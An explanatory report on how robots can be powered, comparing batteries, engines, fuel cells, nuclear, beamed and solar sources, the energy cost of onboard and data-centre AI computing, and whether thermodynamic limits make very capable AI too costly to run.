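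The Chinese carmaker Chery plans to begin mass production of a 600 Wh/kg battery in 2027, according to TechInsights' *China's Chery is about to show its solid-state hand* (2026). Such announcements deserve some suspicion, and even a sound measurement of a cell is little guide to when the battery will be on sale. Donut Lab reported in *Independent test confirms energy density of Donut Battery* that VTT, a Finnish research organisation, had measured its cell at 409 Wh/kg. Electrek replied that VTT had not determined the cell's chemistry, and that Donut Lab had promised a solid-state battery in a production vehicle by the end of March 2026.

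Humanoids may get these cells early, since they need few of them and can bear a high price. Gasgoo's *XPENG Starts Small-Scale Production of Solid-State Battery for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the pack for the company's IRON robot weighs about 30% less than a conventional one and stores about 30% more energy. If both figures describe the same pack, its specific energy is nearly double, but the running time rises by only a little over 30% because XPENG used much of the gain to reduce weight. *Humanoid Robots Emerge as Early Solid-State Battery Market* gives later dates for the large Korean makers. Samsung SDI is aiming for mass production in the second half of 2027, probably for humanoids first, and LG Energy Solution is aiming for 2030 for its humanoid version.

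### Lithium-sulphur and lithium-air

Sulphur holds about eight times as much charge per gram as a nickel-based cathode, at a little over half the voltage. With a lithium-metal anode, the active materials could in theory store about 2,500 Wh/kg. Real cells store far less, partly because sulphur barely conducts electricity and needs carbon mixed in. Sulphur compounds also dissolve and drift across the cell, which uses up the lithium. The highest figure Space Daily gives is about 505 Wh/kg, for a solid-state version.

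Drones have been the first use for lithium-sulphur batteries. Li-S Energy (2026), an Australian maker, announced in September that its battery had kept a long-endurance drone in the air for nearly two hours. In November it announced a new cell with up to 50 times the power of traditional lithium-sulphur chemistry, which it said would open the market for multi-rotor drones. An improvement that large suggests that the older cells gave very little power.

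A lithium-air cell draws oxygen from the surrounding air, as an engine does. Its theoretical limit is about 3,500 Wh/kg, including the weight of the oxygen it takes in as it discharges. Japan's National Institute for Materials Science reported a cell above 500 Wh/kg in 2021. But moisture and carbon dioxide in ordinary air spoil the reaction, and the cells deliver little power and survive few cycles. Aviation Week's *Air Energy’s Lithium-Air Battery Could Enable Bigger Electric Aircraft* describes an American start-up that has raised money to scale up the chemistry and hopes to improve drone performance three- to fourfold.

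| Cell type | Best laboratory or announced figure | On sale in 2026 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite lithium-ion | Close to its limit | 160–300 Wh/kg | Specific energy |
| Silicon anode | 500 Wh/kg | 257–450 Wh/kg | Short life at the high end |
| Semi-solid | 604 Wh/kg | About 360 Wh/kg | Cost |
| All-solid | 600 Wh/kg announced | Early small batches | Contact between solid parts |
| Lithium-sulphur | About 505 Wh/kg | Niche cells for drones | Power and life |
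| Lithium-air | Over 500 Wh/kg | None | Life, power, clean air |

Robot makers may not be in a hurry for any of this. In Robotics Tomorrow's *The Battery Bottleneck Holding Robotics Back*, Jonathan Tan calls energy the constraint that will decide which robotics companies succeed, but he runs a company that sells silicon anodes, which he says store about 30% more energy. *Humanoid Robots and Lithium-ion Batteries* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports that battery companies do most of the talking about humanoid batteries, while robot makers hardly mention them. Their explanation is that a robot that can't yet do useful work gains little from running longer. They estimate that all the humanoids shipped in 2025 needed only 20 MWh of batteries, about as much as a few hundred electric cars.

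### Petrol engines

A robot with electric joints has to turn petrol into electricity before using it, and small engines do this inefficiently. A common 21 kg portable generator delivers 1.8 kW for a little over three hours on 3.6 litres, an efficiency of about 17%. At a quarter of that load, its efficiency drops to about 11%. If a generator built for a 400 W robot reached 15%, each kilogram of petrol would yield nearly 2,000 Wh, still ten times as much as a kilogram of battery. At 400 W of output, the engine would also give off about 2.3 kW of heat.

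Boston Dynamics tried this at a larger scale in the 2000s with BigDog, a four-legged robot that weighed 109 kg and used a 15-horsepower two-stroke engine to pump oil through its hydraulic joints. It once walked 10 km in two and a half hours. One often-quoted estimate puts its cost of transport near 15, roughly ten times that of a battery humanoid. At that rate, the 10 km walk would have burned about 3.4 kg of petrol. The fuel was light, but the robot also had to carry an engine, a pump, a radiator, an exhaust and a lot of oil.

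The successor, LS3, was meant to carry 180 kg of a squad's equipment for 32 km and work for 24 hours without refuelling. US Marines took it on exercises in 2014, and the Marine Corps shelved it the next year, largely because the engine's noise would give away a squad's position. The Marines also tried Spot, a smaller electric robot, which was quiet but could carry only about 18 kg.

LS3's engine was too noisy for soldiers who had to hide. The same engine's exhaust would rule it out in a warehouse or a home, where carbon monoxide can kill people. Noise and exhaust matter much less on a building site or in a forest, where diesel excavators already work all day at 100 kW or more. A machine can be very strong and run for a long time if its owner accepts the noise, the fumes and the size.

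### Fuel cells

A fuel cell makes electricity by combining fuel with oxygen from the air, without burning it. It is quieter than an engine and often more efficient. Hydrogen holds about 33,000 Wh/kg, and a fuel cell turns about half of that into electricity. But a tank strong enough to hold hydrogen at several hundred atmospheres usually weighs about twenty times as much as the gas inside. A full tank therefore yields around 800 Wh of electricity per kilogram, not counting the weight of the fuel cell.

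The South Korean company Doosan advertises a two-hour flight time for its hydrogen drone, about three times that of a camera drone. A humanoid has less room for a hydrogen tank. At 350 atmospheres, 350 grams of hydrogen takes up nearly 15 litres, about the size of a small backpack. The robot would also need hydrogen filling stations.

Methanol is a liquid at room temperature and holds about 5,500 Wh/kg. Portable methanol fuel cells turn roughly a quarter of that into electricity, or about 1,400 Wh per kilogram of fuel. But the units on sale produce only about 15 W per kilogram of their own weight, so a 400 W supply would weigh about 27 kg without fuel. They suit a remote weather station, or a robot that works briefly and then spends hours recharging its battery from the fuel cell.

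### Why nuclear sources don't fit inside a robot

Plutonium-238, the isotope that powers some spacecraft, releases about 630 million Wh per kilogram as it decays, nearly 50,000 times the energy in the same mass of petrol. But half of this energy takes 88 years to come out, so a kilogram of the pure isotope gives off only about 570 W of heat, and nobody can speed up the decay.

A radioisotope generator turns some of that heat into electricity. The one on NASA's Perseverance Mars rover weighs 45 kg and produced about 110 W when new, or 2.4 W/kg, so a robot that averages 400 W would need more than 160 kg of generators. Perseverance can run on so little power because it moves slowly and uses a lithium-ion battery when it needs more than the generator supplies.

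Physics is only part of the reason, because the generator converts only about 6% of the heat into electricity and much of its weight is casing that must survive a rocket accident. Better converters could perhaps double the power per kilogram. Supply would still be a problem, since a generator of Perseverance's design would need about 17 kg of plutonium oxide to produce 400 W, and the United States aims to make 1.5 kg a year. Isotopes that decay faster give more power for a shorter time. Polonium-210 gives off about 140 W per gram, but half of it decays in 138 days, and a speck of it inside the body can kill. It also produces heat even when the robot is switched off.

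Coin-sized "nuclear batteries" are weaker still. Betavolt, a Chinese company, announced one in 2024 that should last 50 years and produces 100 millionths of a watt. Running the 400 W robot would take four million of them, with a total volume of about 4.5 cubic metres.

A reactor's operator can adjust its power output, because the reactor splits atoms in a chain reaction instead of relying on their natural decay. But the reaction needs a minimum amount of fuel, or too many neutrons escape. NASA's small Kilopower design used a 28 kg uranium core, and a 1 kW version weighed about 400 kg. Its shield protected only one side. A reactor in a robot that worked near people would need shielding on all sides, which is one reason fission and fusion belong in power stations.

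### Beamed power and solar panels

A robot can also receive energy from outside while it works. Beams spread with distance, by an amount that depends on the wavelength:

width of spot ≈ 2.4 × wavelength × distance ÷ width of transmitter

A dish 10 metres across, transmitting 5-centimetre microwaves, would produce a spot about 12 metres wide at one kilometre, so a robot would catch only a percent or two of the power. The usual international safety guideline limits public exposure to 10 W/m², at which half a square metre of antenna would collect 5 W. Supplying 400 W would take about a hundred times the guideline limit.

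Laser light has a wavelength tens of thousands of times shorter, so a small lens can aim it at a small receiver. In 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, reported sending more than 800 W over 8.6 km for 30 seconds, enough for two of these robots. At shorter distances, the system turned about a fifth of the laser's light into electricity. Fog, a wall or a passing truck will interrupt the beam, which is also bright enough to blind people. To power one robot, a receiver of a tenth of a square metre that converted half the light would need 8,000 W/m², about eight times full sunlight. Beams therefore make more sense for drones, or for robots in places without people.

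Full sunlight delivers about 1,000 W/m², and a good panel converts 22% of it. Half a square metre of panel, a generous area for a humanoid, would produce 110 W facing the noon sun. In a sunny place with the equivalent of five full hours of sun, it would collect 0.55 kWh a day, an average of 23 W. Indoors it would produce less than a watt. The solar-powered aircraft Zephyr has stayed up for more than two months at a time, but it carries its panels on a 25-metre wing and weighs only about 75 kg. A walking robot can't do the same, but it could fully charge a 2 kWh battery by lying in the sun for four days, which is useful if it has plenty of time and no one to plug it in.

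### The same humanoid on each source

The humanoid here is the earlier 50 kg example, which has a 10 kg energy store and averages 400 W while walking. For batteries, the usable energy is 80% of the cells' rating, which allows for the casing and a reserve. The petrol and hydrogen systems include a small battery for peaks.

| Source | What the 10 kg contains | Electricity | Running time at 400 W |
|---|---|---|---|
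| Lithium-ion, 250 Wh/kg cells | Battery | 2 kWh | 5 hours |
| Silicon anode, 400 Wh/kg cells | Battery | 3.2 kWh | 8 hours |
| Silicon or solid-state, 500 Wh/kg cells | Battery | 4 kWh | 10 hours |
| Best laboratory cell, 604 Wh/kg | Battery | 4.8 kWh | 12 hours |
| Lithium-air, if cells reach 1,000 Wh/kg | Battery | 8 kWh | 20 hours |
| Petrol generator, 15% efficient | 6 kg of equipment, 4 kg of petrol | 7.8 kWh | 19.5 hours |
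| Hydrogen fuel cell, 50% efficient | 3 kg of equipment, 7 kg full tank | 5.8 kWh | 15 hours |
| Methanol fuel cell | 8 kg of equipment, 2 kg of methanol | 2.8 kWh | None; gives 120 W for 23 hours |
| Radioisotope generator | Generator giving 24 W | 0.58 kWh a day | 1.4 hours a day, with a battery added |
| Solar panel, half a square metre | Limited by area, not weight | 0.55 kWh a day | 1.4 hours a day, with a battery added |
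| Laser | Receiver and cooling | No store | While the beam is on it |

The running times in the petrol and hydrogen rows depend heavily on how light the equipment can be. Replacing two kilograms of fuel with a heavier generator would halve the petrol robot's time to under ten hours, about the same as with the 500 Wh/kg battery, and the robot would be much noisier. The battery times are less sensitive to equipment weight, and cutting power use would extend them by just as large a proportion. If better joints and more time standing still reduced average power to 200 W, today's battery would also last ten hours.

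## The energy cost of a robot's computing

A robot's computer runs off the same battery as its motors. The computer's power use depends on how much of the computing must be done on the robot and how much can be sent to a data centre, and that split depends on how long each decision can wait.

### What a robot has to compute

A standing humanoid must correct its balance with almost no delay because it behaves like an upside-down pendulum, tipping faster and faster once it starts to tip. If its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the ground, an error grows by a factor of about 2.7 every √(0.9/9.8) = 0.3 seconds. If a correction arrives 20 milliseconds late, the error is 7% larger. After 250 milliseconds the error has more than doubled, and after a second it is 27 times as large, which usually means a fall.

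Balancing takes very little computation. A learned walking controller may have about a million parameters, the numbers that a neural network adjusts during training. Each run takes roughly two operations per parameter, so running the controller 50 times a second takes about 100 million operations a second. The fastest robot computers can do millions of times as many.

The heavy computing comes from larger models. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which an embodied reasoning model plans the task and a vision-language-action (VLA) model turns the plan into low-level commands. Many VLA models produce about a second of movement at a time. The robot can carry out one batch while it waits for the next, so a short delay doesn't interrupt its movement.

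| Job | Typical rate | Delay it can stand | Usual place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor current | Thousands of times a second | Under 1 ms | Chips in the joints |
| Balance and walking | 50–1,000 times a second | 10–20 ms | On board |
| Seeing obstacles | 10–60 times a second | About 100 ms | On board |
| Arm and hand movements, in batches | 2–10 times a second | 100–300 ms | On board or remote |
| Planning | Every few seconds or less often | A second or more | On board or remote |

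These figures are rough, and the last two rows assume that nothing important moves in the meantime. That assumption fails for a robot catching a falling glass, which can't use a plan that is a second old.

The speed of light accounts for only a small part of the network delay. Light in an optical fibre takes about 10 milliseconds to travel to a data centre 1,000 km away and back. Radio links and busy networks add more, and running the model often adds the most. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on connecting AI agents to robots, attributes the delay between commands to both slow reasoning and limited internet speeds. Google wants its planner to answer robots in under a second (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*).

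### The computers on board

Nvidia's Jetson computers are common in research robots and humanoids. Jetson Thor, the most powerful of those listed here, went on sale in August 2025, and a smaller version, the T4000, followed in January 2026.

| Computer | Power | Memory | Most tokens per second from a 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | 7–25 W | 8 GB | 29 |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 15–60 W | 64 GB | 58 |
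| Jetson T4000 | 40–70 W | 64 GB | 78 |
| Jetson Thor (T5000) | 40–130 W | 128 GB | 78 |

The power ranges are the ranges of caps an owner can set. An owner can cap Thor at 40 W, for example, but it will then respond more slowly. A lightly loaded computer draws less than its cap.

The last column is a calculated ceiling on tokens per second. A language model produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and some robot models produce movements as tokens too. To produce one token, the chip has to read every parameter from memory. Seven billion parameters at 4 bits each take up 3.5 GB, and Thor's memory can supply 273 GB a second, so Thor can produce at most 78 tokens a second. The T4000 has equally fast memory and the same ceiling at about half the power, but it is slower at work limited by arithmetic speed, such as processing images.

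Models that control robots are small enough to fit in Thor's memory. π0, from the American start-up Physical Intelligence, has 3.3 billion parameters. Helix, which the humanoid maker Figure introduced in 2025, runs entirely on the robot. Its 7-billion-parameter model interprets the scene seven to nine times a second, and an 80-million-parameter model moves the upper body 200 times a second. The largest general-purpose models would not fit, since a model with a trillion parameters needs 500 GB even at 4 bits per parameter, about four times Thor's memory.

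### What 130 watts costs

Suppose a humanoid has a 2.3 kWh battery and uses 1.15 kW on average, like Tesla's Optimus Gen 2, and that 130 W of this goes to a Thor at full power. (Tesla uses its own computer, so this is only an example.) Computing then takes 11% of the power. The robot runs for 120 minutes, 15 minutes less than it would if the computer used no power.

The same computer raises power use by a much larger percentage in a robot that otherwise uses less power. The table shows the effect of adding it to the 50 kg humanoid and the small drone from the earlier examples, ignoring the computer's weight.

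| Machine | Power without the computer | Share taken by 130 W of computing | Running time without it | Running time with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid with a 2.3 kWh battery | 1,020 W | 11% | 135 minutes | 120 minutes |
| 50 kg humanoid with a 2 kWh battery | 400 W | 25% | 300 minutes | 226 minutes |
| Drone with a half-kilogram battery | 163 W | 44% | 37 minutes | 20 minutes |

As engineers make robots' bodies more efficient, computing will take up a larger share of the energy robots use. It already matters for a robot that mostly stands still. X2-N draws 74 W standing, and adding a Thor running at full power would nearly triple that.

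However, a better computer can save energy if it makes the robot quicker. Replacing the first humanoid's Thor with a 30 W computer would lower its average power to 1,050 W. But if a job that took 50 seconds with Thor then took 60, the robot would use 63 kJ for it instead of 57.5 kJ, and would get less done on each charge.

Improvements of that size do happen. Dotson (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model* that Gemini Robotics 2.5 completes tasks 20% to 30% faster than the previous version.

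### Smaller models, fewer bits and split designs

Halving the number of parameters in a model roughly halves both the arithmetic and the data the chip reads from memory. Lowering numerical precision stores each parameter in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts memory traffic to a quarter, which saves energy because moving data accounts for much of the chip's energy use.

Running a model at lower precision may barely reduce a robot's performance, though it saves energy only on a chip that handles that precision well. The 2024 paper on OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, compared several precisions on a real robot arm. The 16-bit version used 16.8 GB of memory and succeeded in 71.3% of trials, while the 4-bit version used 7 GB and succeeded in 71.9%. The 8-bit version succeeded in only 58.1% because it ran more slowly than the other two on the test hardware, which delayed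 the robot's commands.

A split design keeps a small, fast model on the robot and puts a large, slow one elsewhere. In the first Gemini Robotics, from March 2025, a large model in the cloud produced its output within 160 milliseconds, and a small model on the robot turned that output into movements. Going from camera image to movement took about 250 milliseconds, but the robot received 50 commands a second because each output contained a batch of them.

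When Physical Intelligence ran π0 on a desktop graphics card attached to the robot, the model took 73 milliseconds to produce one batch of movements. With the card elsewhere and connected wirelessly, it took 86 milliseconds. The network therefore added only 13 milliseconds, and the robot needed a new batch no more than once every half second. The test used a good link to a nearby machine, though, and the delay would be longer on a crowded mobile network.

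More efficient chips will also help. If AI hardware keeps improving at the rate Epoch AI estimates, work that now takes Thor 130 W will take about 66 W in two years. Chips still use far more energy per operation than the physical minimum. Robot makers may well use the gain to run larger models instead of extending running times.

### General-purpose models as robot drivers

The case for remote computing has become stronger because the most capable models, which are much too large to run on a robot, have become good at controlling one. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test in which language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. The models attempted ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task, kept only the notes and code it had written,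 and was then tested on ten new scenes.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But together the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

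OpenAI and Anthropic provide these models over a network, so the computation took place in data centres. The robot was simulated and had no battery. The results show what a robot could gain from a link to a large model, but they do not measure how much energy this would use.

A large model also needs a faster controller beneath it. In Anthropic's own tests, published in July 2026, language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but they could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. That suits a split design, since the controller is small enough to run on the robot.

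*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes tests by the data company Toloka on a two-armed robot. The robot succeeded in 90% of the harder object-selection trials when GPT-6 Astra chose its movements from camera images, compared with 30% under conventional control software. Toloka had to adjust the set-up for the model's delay, and each episode cost about $5.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) found similar results across several benchmarks. General-purpose language models now rank first and second in its index of robot control, ahead of every model designed for robots. But the robots are still slow, and the smartest systems cost the most.

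Waiting for a slow computation also drains the battery. A robot that draws 74 W while standing uses 740 joules during a ten-second wait for an answer, and several times that if it is holding something heavy. Reusing code can avoid some of this waiting. Once a large model has written a working routine for opening a particular door, the robot can run the routine on a small processor without querying the model again, at least until the door changes.

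### Where Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs

Google DeepMind's robot models use both onboard and data-centre computing. Its *Gemini Robotics 2.5* lists a main VLA model, an embodied reasoning model that plans, and a lighter VLA model that runs on the robot's own hardware. The July version of the lighter model was derived from Gemma, Google's family of small open models, according to *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026). Developers who use the reasoning model through Google AI Studio, an online service, depend on a data centre. Google's description doesn't specify where the main VLA model runs.

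The best evidence of useful work comes from Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids picked metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. They succeeded 96% of the time. The reasoning model tracked the job's progress while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

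Google did not disclose how many trials it ran, how long they lasted or how fast the robots worked. Without knowing the robots' speed and where the main model ran, outsiders cannot calculate the energy used per bracket. A factory can easily support a model running either on the robot or remotely, because it can have a charger close by and a reliable network.

### Data-centre power per robot

Remote computing moves most of the large models' power demand from the robot's battery to the grid. If the 1.15 kW humanoid kept only a 30 W computer for balance and vision, it would run for 131 minutes instead of 120, minus a minute or so for the power the radio uses. Access to a much larger model is a better reason to depend on a network than this small gain in runtime.

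The power that the data centre uses for each robot is

data-centre power per robot = energy per query × queries per second

This estimate assumes that one AI chip draws 1,400 W, including its share of server and cooling power. The chip performs 400 trillion operations a second when processing input and 100 trillion when generating output, because generating one token at a time leaves much of the chip idle while data arrives from memory. The estimate also assumes that each token takes two operations per model parameter.

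A 3-billion-parameter VLA model that reads 1,000 tokens, mostly from images, needs 6 trillion operations per query. Each query keeps the chip busy for 0.015 seconds and uses 21 joules. The π0 timing supports a figure of this size, since a card rated at 450 W uses at most 33 joules in 73 milliseconds.

The planner's energy use is more of a guess, because developers rarely publish the size of their best models. If the planner uses 100 billion parameters for each token, reading 1,000 new tokens takes 700 joules and writing 100 takes another 280.

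| Remote work for one robot | Energy per query | Power if the chips are always busy | Power if they are busy half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, once a minute | 980 J | 16 W | 33 W |
| VLA model, twice a second | 21 J | 42 W | 84 W |
| Planner, every 10 seconds | 980 J | 98 W | 196 W |
| VLA model, plus planner every 10 seconds | – | 140 W | 280 W |
| Large model making every decision, once a second | 980 J | 980 W | 1,960 W |

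The last column is on the high side, since it assumes that idle chips draw full power.

A reasonable estimate for a robot with a split design is therefore 140 to 280 W of data-centre power while it is active, somewhat more than a Thor uses. A robot that asks for help only when it gets stuck needs much less. A robot that has a large model make every decision may need as much power in the data centre as in its body. Writing 1,000 extra tokens of reasoning every 10 seconds would add 280 W.

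Most of this extra energy is cheap. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, 280 W costs 67 cents a day. Electricity was also a small part of the $5 that Toloka paid for one episode. If chips cost ten times as much as the power to run them, electricity accounted for at most 45 cents, which buys less than 6 kWh at 8 cents per kWh. The actual amount was probably far lower, because the price also has to cover OpenAI's staff and research. For now, the price of controlling robots this way is a bigger limit than the energy it uses.

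A robot that leaves its planning to a data centre also depends on its connection. It stops making new plans when it loses signal in a basement, when the network is overloaded or when the provider has an outage, which can stop a whole fleet at once. Google DeepMind (2025) presented its first on-robot model partly as an answer to delay and poor connections. A company can also run the planning on a server in its own building, which saves the robot's battery and keeps the delay short, but this only helps robots that stay within range. If the connection fails, a robot with a 7-billion-parameter model on board can probably finish a familiar job, while one with only a balance controller can stay on its feet or sit down until the connection returns.

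## Whether physics makes very capable AI too costly to power

A large model that makes every decision for a robot may use a kilowatt or two in a data centre, which is easy to supply. Some writers argue that a machine much more capable than people would need vastly more power, perhaps more than civilisation can generate, because every computation uses energy and chips use far more of it than brains do. The minimum energy that physics requires for computation is tiny, and today's chips use far more than that.

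### The least energy a computation can use

A computer stores each bit, a 0 or a 1, in one of two physical states. Erasing the bit resets it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one. Under the second law of thermodynamics total disorder cannot fall, so the disorder that disappears from the bit has to turn up in the surroundings as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least possible amount in 1961:

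E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the absolute temperature, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, the Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At that limit, one watt would be enough for about 350 billion billion erasures a second.

Cooling the computer doesn't avoid this limit. At 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, an erasure takes only a quarter as much energy, but even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy saved to pump the heat back out to the warm room.

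The limit applies to erasing bits, and many steps in a computation erase few or none. A computer that adds two 16-bit numbers and keeps only the sum erases about 16 bits, which takes at least 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules.

### Why practical chips use so much more

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects typical figures for the energy use of standard silicon chips. A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule.

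| Operation | Energy | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 0.0001–0.1 pJ | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | 0.15 pJ | 50 million |
| Sending one bit across the chip | 0.6 pJ | 200 million |
| Reading one bit from separate memory | 5 pJ | 1.7 billion |

Part of the gap comes from the need for reliable switching. An energy barrier of height E keeps a bit in its state, but random heat motion sometimes knocks it over the barrier, with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT). If the barrier is only as high as the Landauer limit, kT ln 2, that probability is one half and the bit is useless. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, the barrier must be about 80 times the Landauer limit to keep errors to one a day.

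Sending data along wires takes more energy than that. To send a bit, the chip charges a wire to a voltage V, and the energy involved is ½CV², where C is the wire's capacitance (how much charge it takes up per volt). With typical values, sending a bit along a millimetre of wire takes about 0.05 pJ, or 17 million times the Landauer limit. Smaller transistors don't help much, because they hardly change a wire's capacitance per millimetre. Reading a 16-bit number from separate memory takes about 80 pJ, over a hundred times what the H100 uses for one operation, so designers try to use each number many times once it is on the chip.

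Ho and colleagues estimated how energy-efficient chips could become if transistors and wires were as small, and voltages as low, as seems feasible. Their central estimate is about 290 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the H100's efficiency. The one-standard-deviation range is wide, from about 40 to 1,000 times.

That ceiling assumes a chip that loses the energy stored in each transistor and wire whenever it switches, as nearly all chips do. A reversible computer would recover most of that energy and avoid erasing bits, so it could in principle use less energy per operation than even the Landauer limit. Few people are trying to build one. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), interview notes from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Wolpert says contemporary statistical physicists regard the idea as a non-starter.

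### Chips against the brain

The human brain runs on roughly 20 W, though some estimates are as low as 10 W. It has about 200 trillion synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes a signal to another. On average, each is active about once every two seconds, for a total of 100 trillion synaptic events a second. If each event is equivalent to between one and ten arithmetic operations, the brain does 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion operations a second.

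Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule for Nvidia's H100 and 2.1 trillion for Meta's MTIA, the most efficient chip at the time. At that rate of improvement, the most efficient chip would reach about 4 trillion in 2026. Nvidia's B200, a successor to the H100, performs about 2.25 trillion based on its rated figures, so 2 to 4 trillion is a fair range for current chips.

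| System | Operations per joule | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 1.4 trillion | 0.7 pJ |
| AI chips in 2026 | 2–4 trillion | 0.25–0.5 pJ |
| Brain at 20 W | 5–50 trillion | 0.02–0.2 pJ |
| Estimated ceiling for conventional chips | 290 trillion | 0.003 pJ |

On this count the brain is somewhere between slightly more energy-efficient than a current chip and 25 times as efficient. The comparison is rough, because a synapse stores a memory, adjusts its strength and processes a signal in one place, while the chip's figure covers only arithmetic. The chip's figure is also a peak. Under the assumptions used earlier for robot planning, a chip writing text does only about 70 billion operations per joule.

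The brain uses most of its 20 W whether or not it is working on a hard task. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think* (2025) describes a review by Sharna Jamadar and colleagues, which found that effortful tasks use only about 5% more energy than resting brain activity. How the brain compares with a chip also depends on the task. If someone takes a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers, their brain uses about 1,200 joules in that time, while a chip needs less than a billionth of a joule for the same multiplication. The brain compares far better at recognising a face or learning a new job from a few examples.

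### The cost of simulating a brain

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, reach a very different ratio, putting the brain's advantage at 27 trillion to one. They conclude that energy requirements make an artificial superintelligence, a system significantly more intelligent than people, highly unlikely on current kinds of computer.

Their equation multiplies four things:

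power needed = power of one brain × brain's efficiency advantage × number of people to outdo × margin of superiority

The estimate of the efficiency advantage comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million neurons took a supercomputer more than eight hours at 270 kW. Stiefel and Coggan scale that power use up to a human brain, then correct for the simulation running 30,000 times slower than real time. They set the margin of superiority at three because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

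| Step | Power |
|---|---|
| 10 million neurons, simulated slowly | 270 kW |
| Mouse brain, 100 million neurons | 2.7 MW |
| Human brain, 100 billion neurons | 2.7 GW |
| Human brain at full speed | 81 TW |
| Three times one human brain | 240 TW |
| Three times all 8 billion human brains | 1.9 × 10²⁴ W |

The last line is about 11 million times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The paper's totals are four times higher because it divides 2.7 GW by the brain's 12 W and gets 900 million instead of 225 million. The error hardly matters, since even 240 TW is 200 times the generating capacity of the United States.

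The argument depends on the premise that a machine can equal human intelligence only by doing as much computation as the brain, and it measures that amount by the computation needed to simulate the brain. Stiefel and Coggan compare a car with an ox, which need the same energy to pull a cart a given distance. But their figure is closer to the energy needed to simulate the ox, muscle fibre by muscle fibre. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes far more computation than adding the numbers, so the energy used by the simulation is not a measure of the energy needed for addition.

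The Landauer limit gives a way to check the premise. At body temperature, 20 W is enough for at most 6.7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. The scaled-up simulation would perform about 4 × 10²³ arithmetic operations for each second of brain activity, some 60 times as many, and each operation normally erases several bits. Even if the supercomputer ran at a tenth of its rated speed, the simulation would still perform more operations than the brain has the energy to erase bits. So unless warm, noisy brain tissue computes while erasing almost nothing, most of the simulation's arithmetic has no counterpart in the brain's computing. Professor Kaplan made a similar point to Open Philanthropy, describing limits based on Landauer's principle as a helpful counter to the view that matching the brain takes very detailed biophysical simulation.

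Stiefel and Coggan consider a machine that copies what neurons do without copying their biology. They allow that it might cut power use by a factor of 1,000 but say this would not solve the problem. They are right about their full case, a system that outdoes all of humanity at once. But for a system three times as capable as one person, the same saving reduces their published 970 TW to 0.97 TW, which is less than the 1.2 TW of American capacity they compare it with. The rest of their case for impossibility depends on multiplying by 8 billion, and a machine could be far more capable than any individual human without outdoing all of humanity.

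### Whether the brain is already near the limit

Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, also argues from the physics of computation, but its conclusion is about how fast AI could improve. If the brain is a million times less efficient than physics allows, roughly as the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had claimed, hardware that matched it could still become a million times more efficient. That is about two decades of hardware progress, which a capable AI might make much faster. If the brain is instead close to the practical limit, most of the possible gains will already have been made when a machine matches it, and later progress will be slower.

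Cannell argues for the second case. A reliable bit needs about one electronvolt, or 56 times the Landauer limit, and in his model a signal uses that much energy for every nanometre of wire. That is about 0.1 pJ per bit per millimetre, close to the figure for real chip wires. For the full length of the brain's wiring, the model gives up to 1 W for signalling, and a separate estimate adds 0.1 to 1 W for the synapses. A brain that runs on 10 W would therefore be within about a factor of ten of the limit.

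Physicists and engineers on the forum disputed the model. DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, pointed out that a computer can in principle recover the energy that holds a bit steady, so only kT ln 2 has to become heat, however reliable the bit is. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell replied that he had meant conventional computers, which do lose the energy that holds a bit steady, and accepted that he should say so each time.

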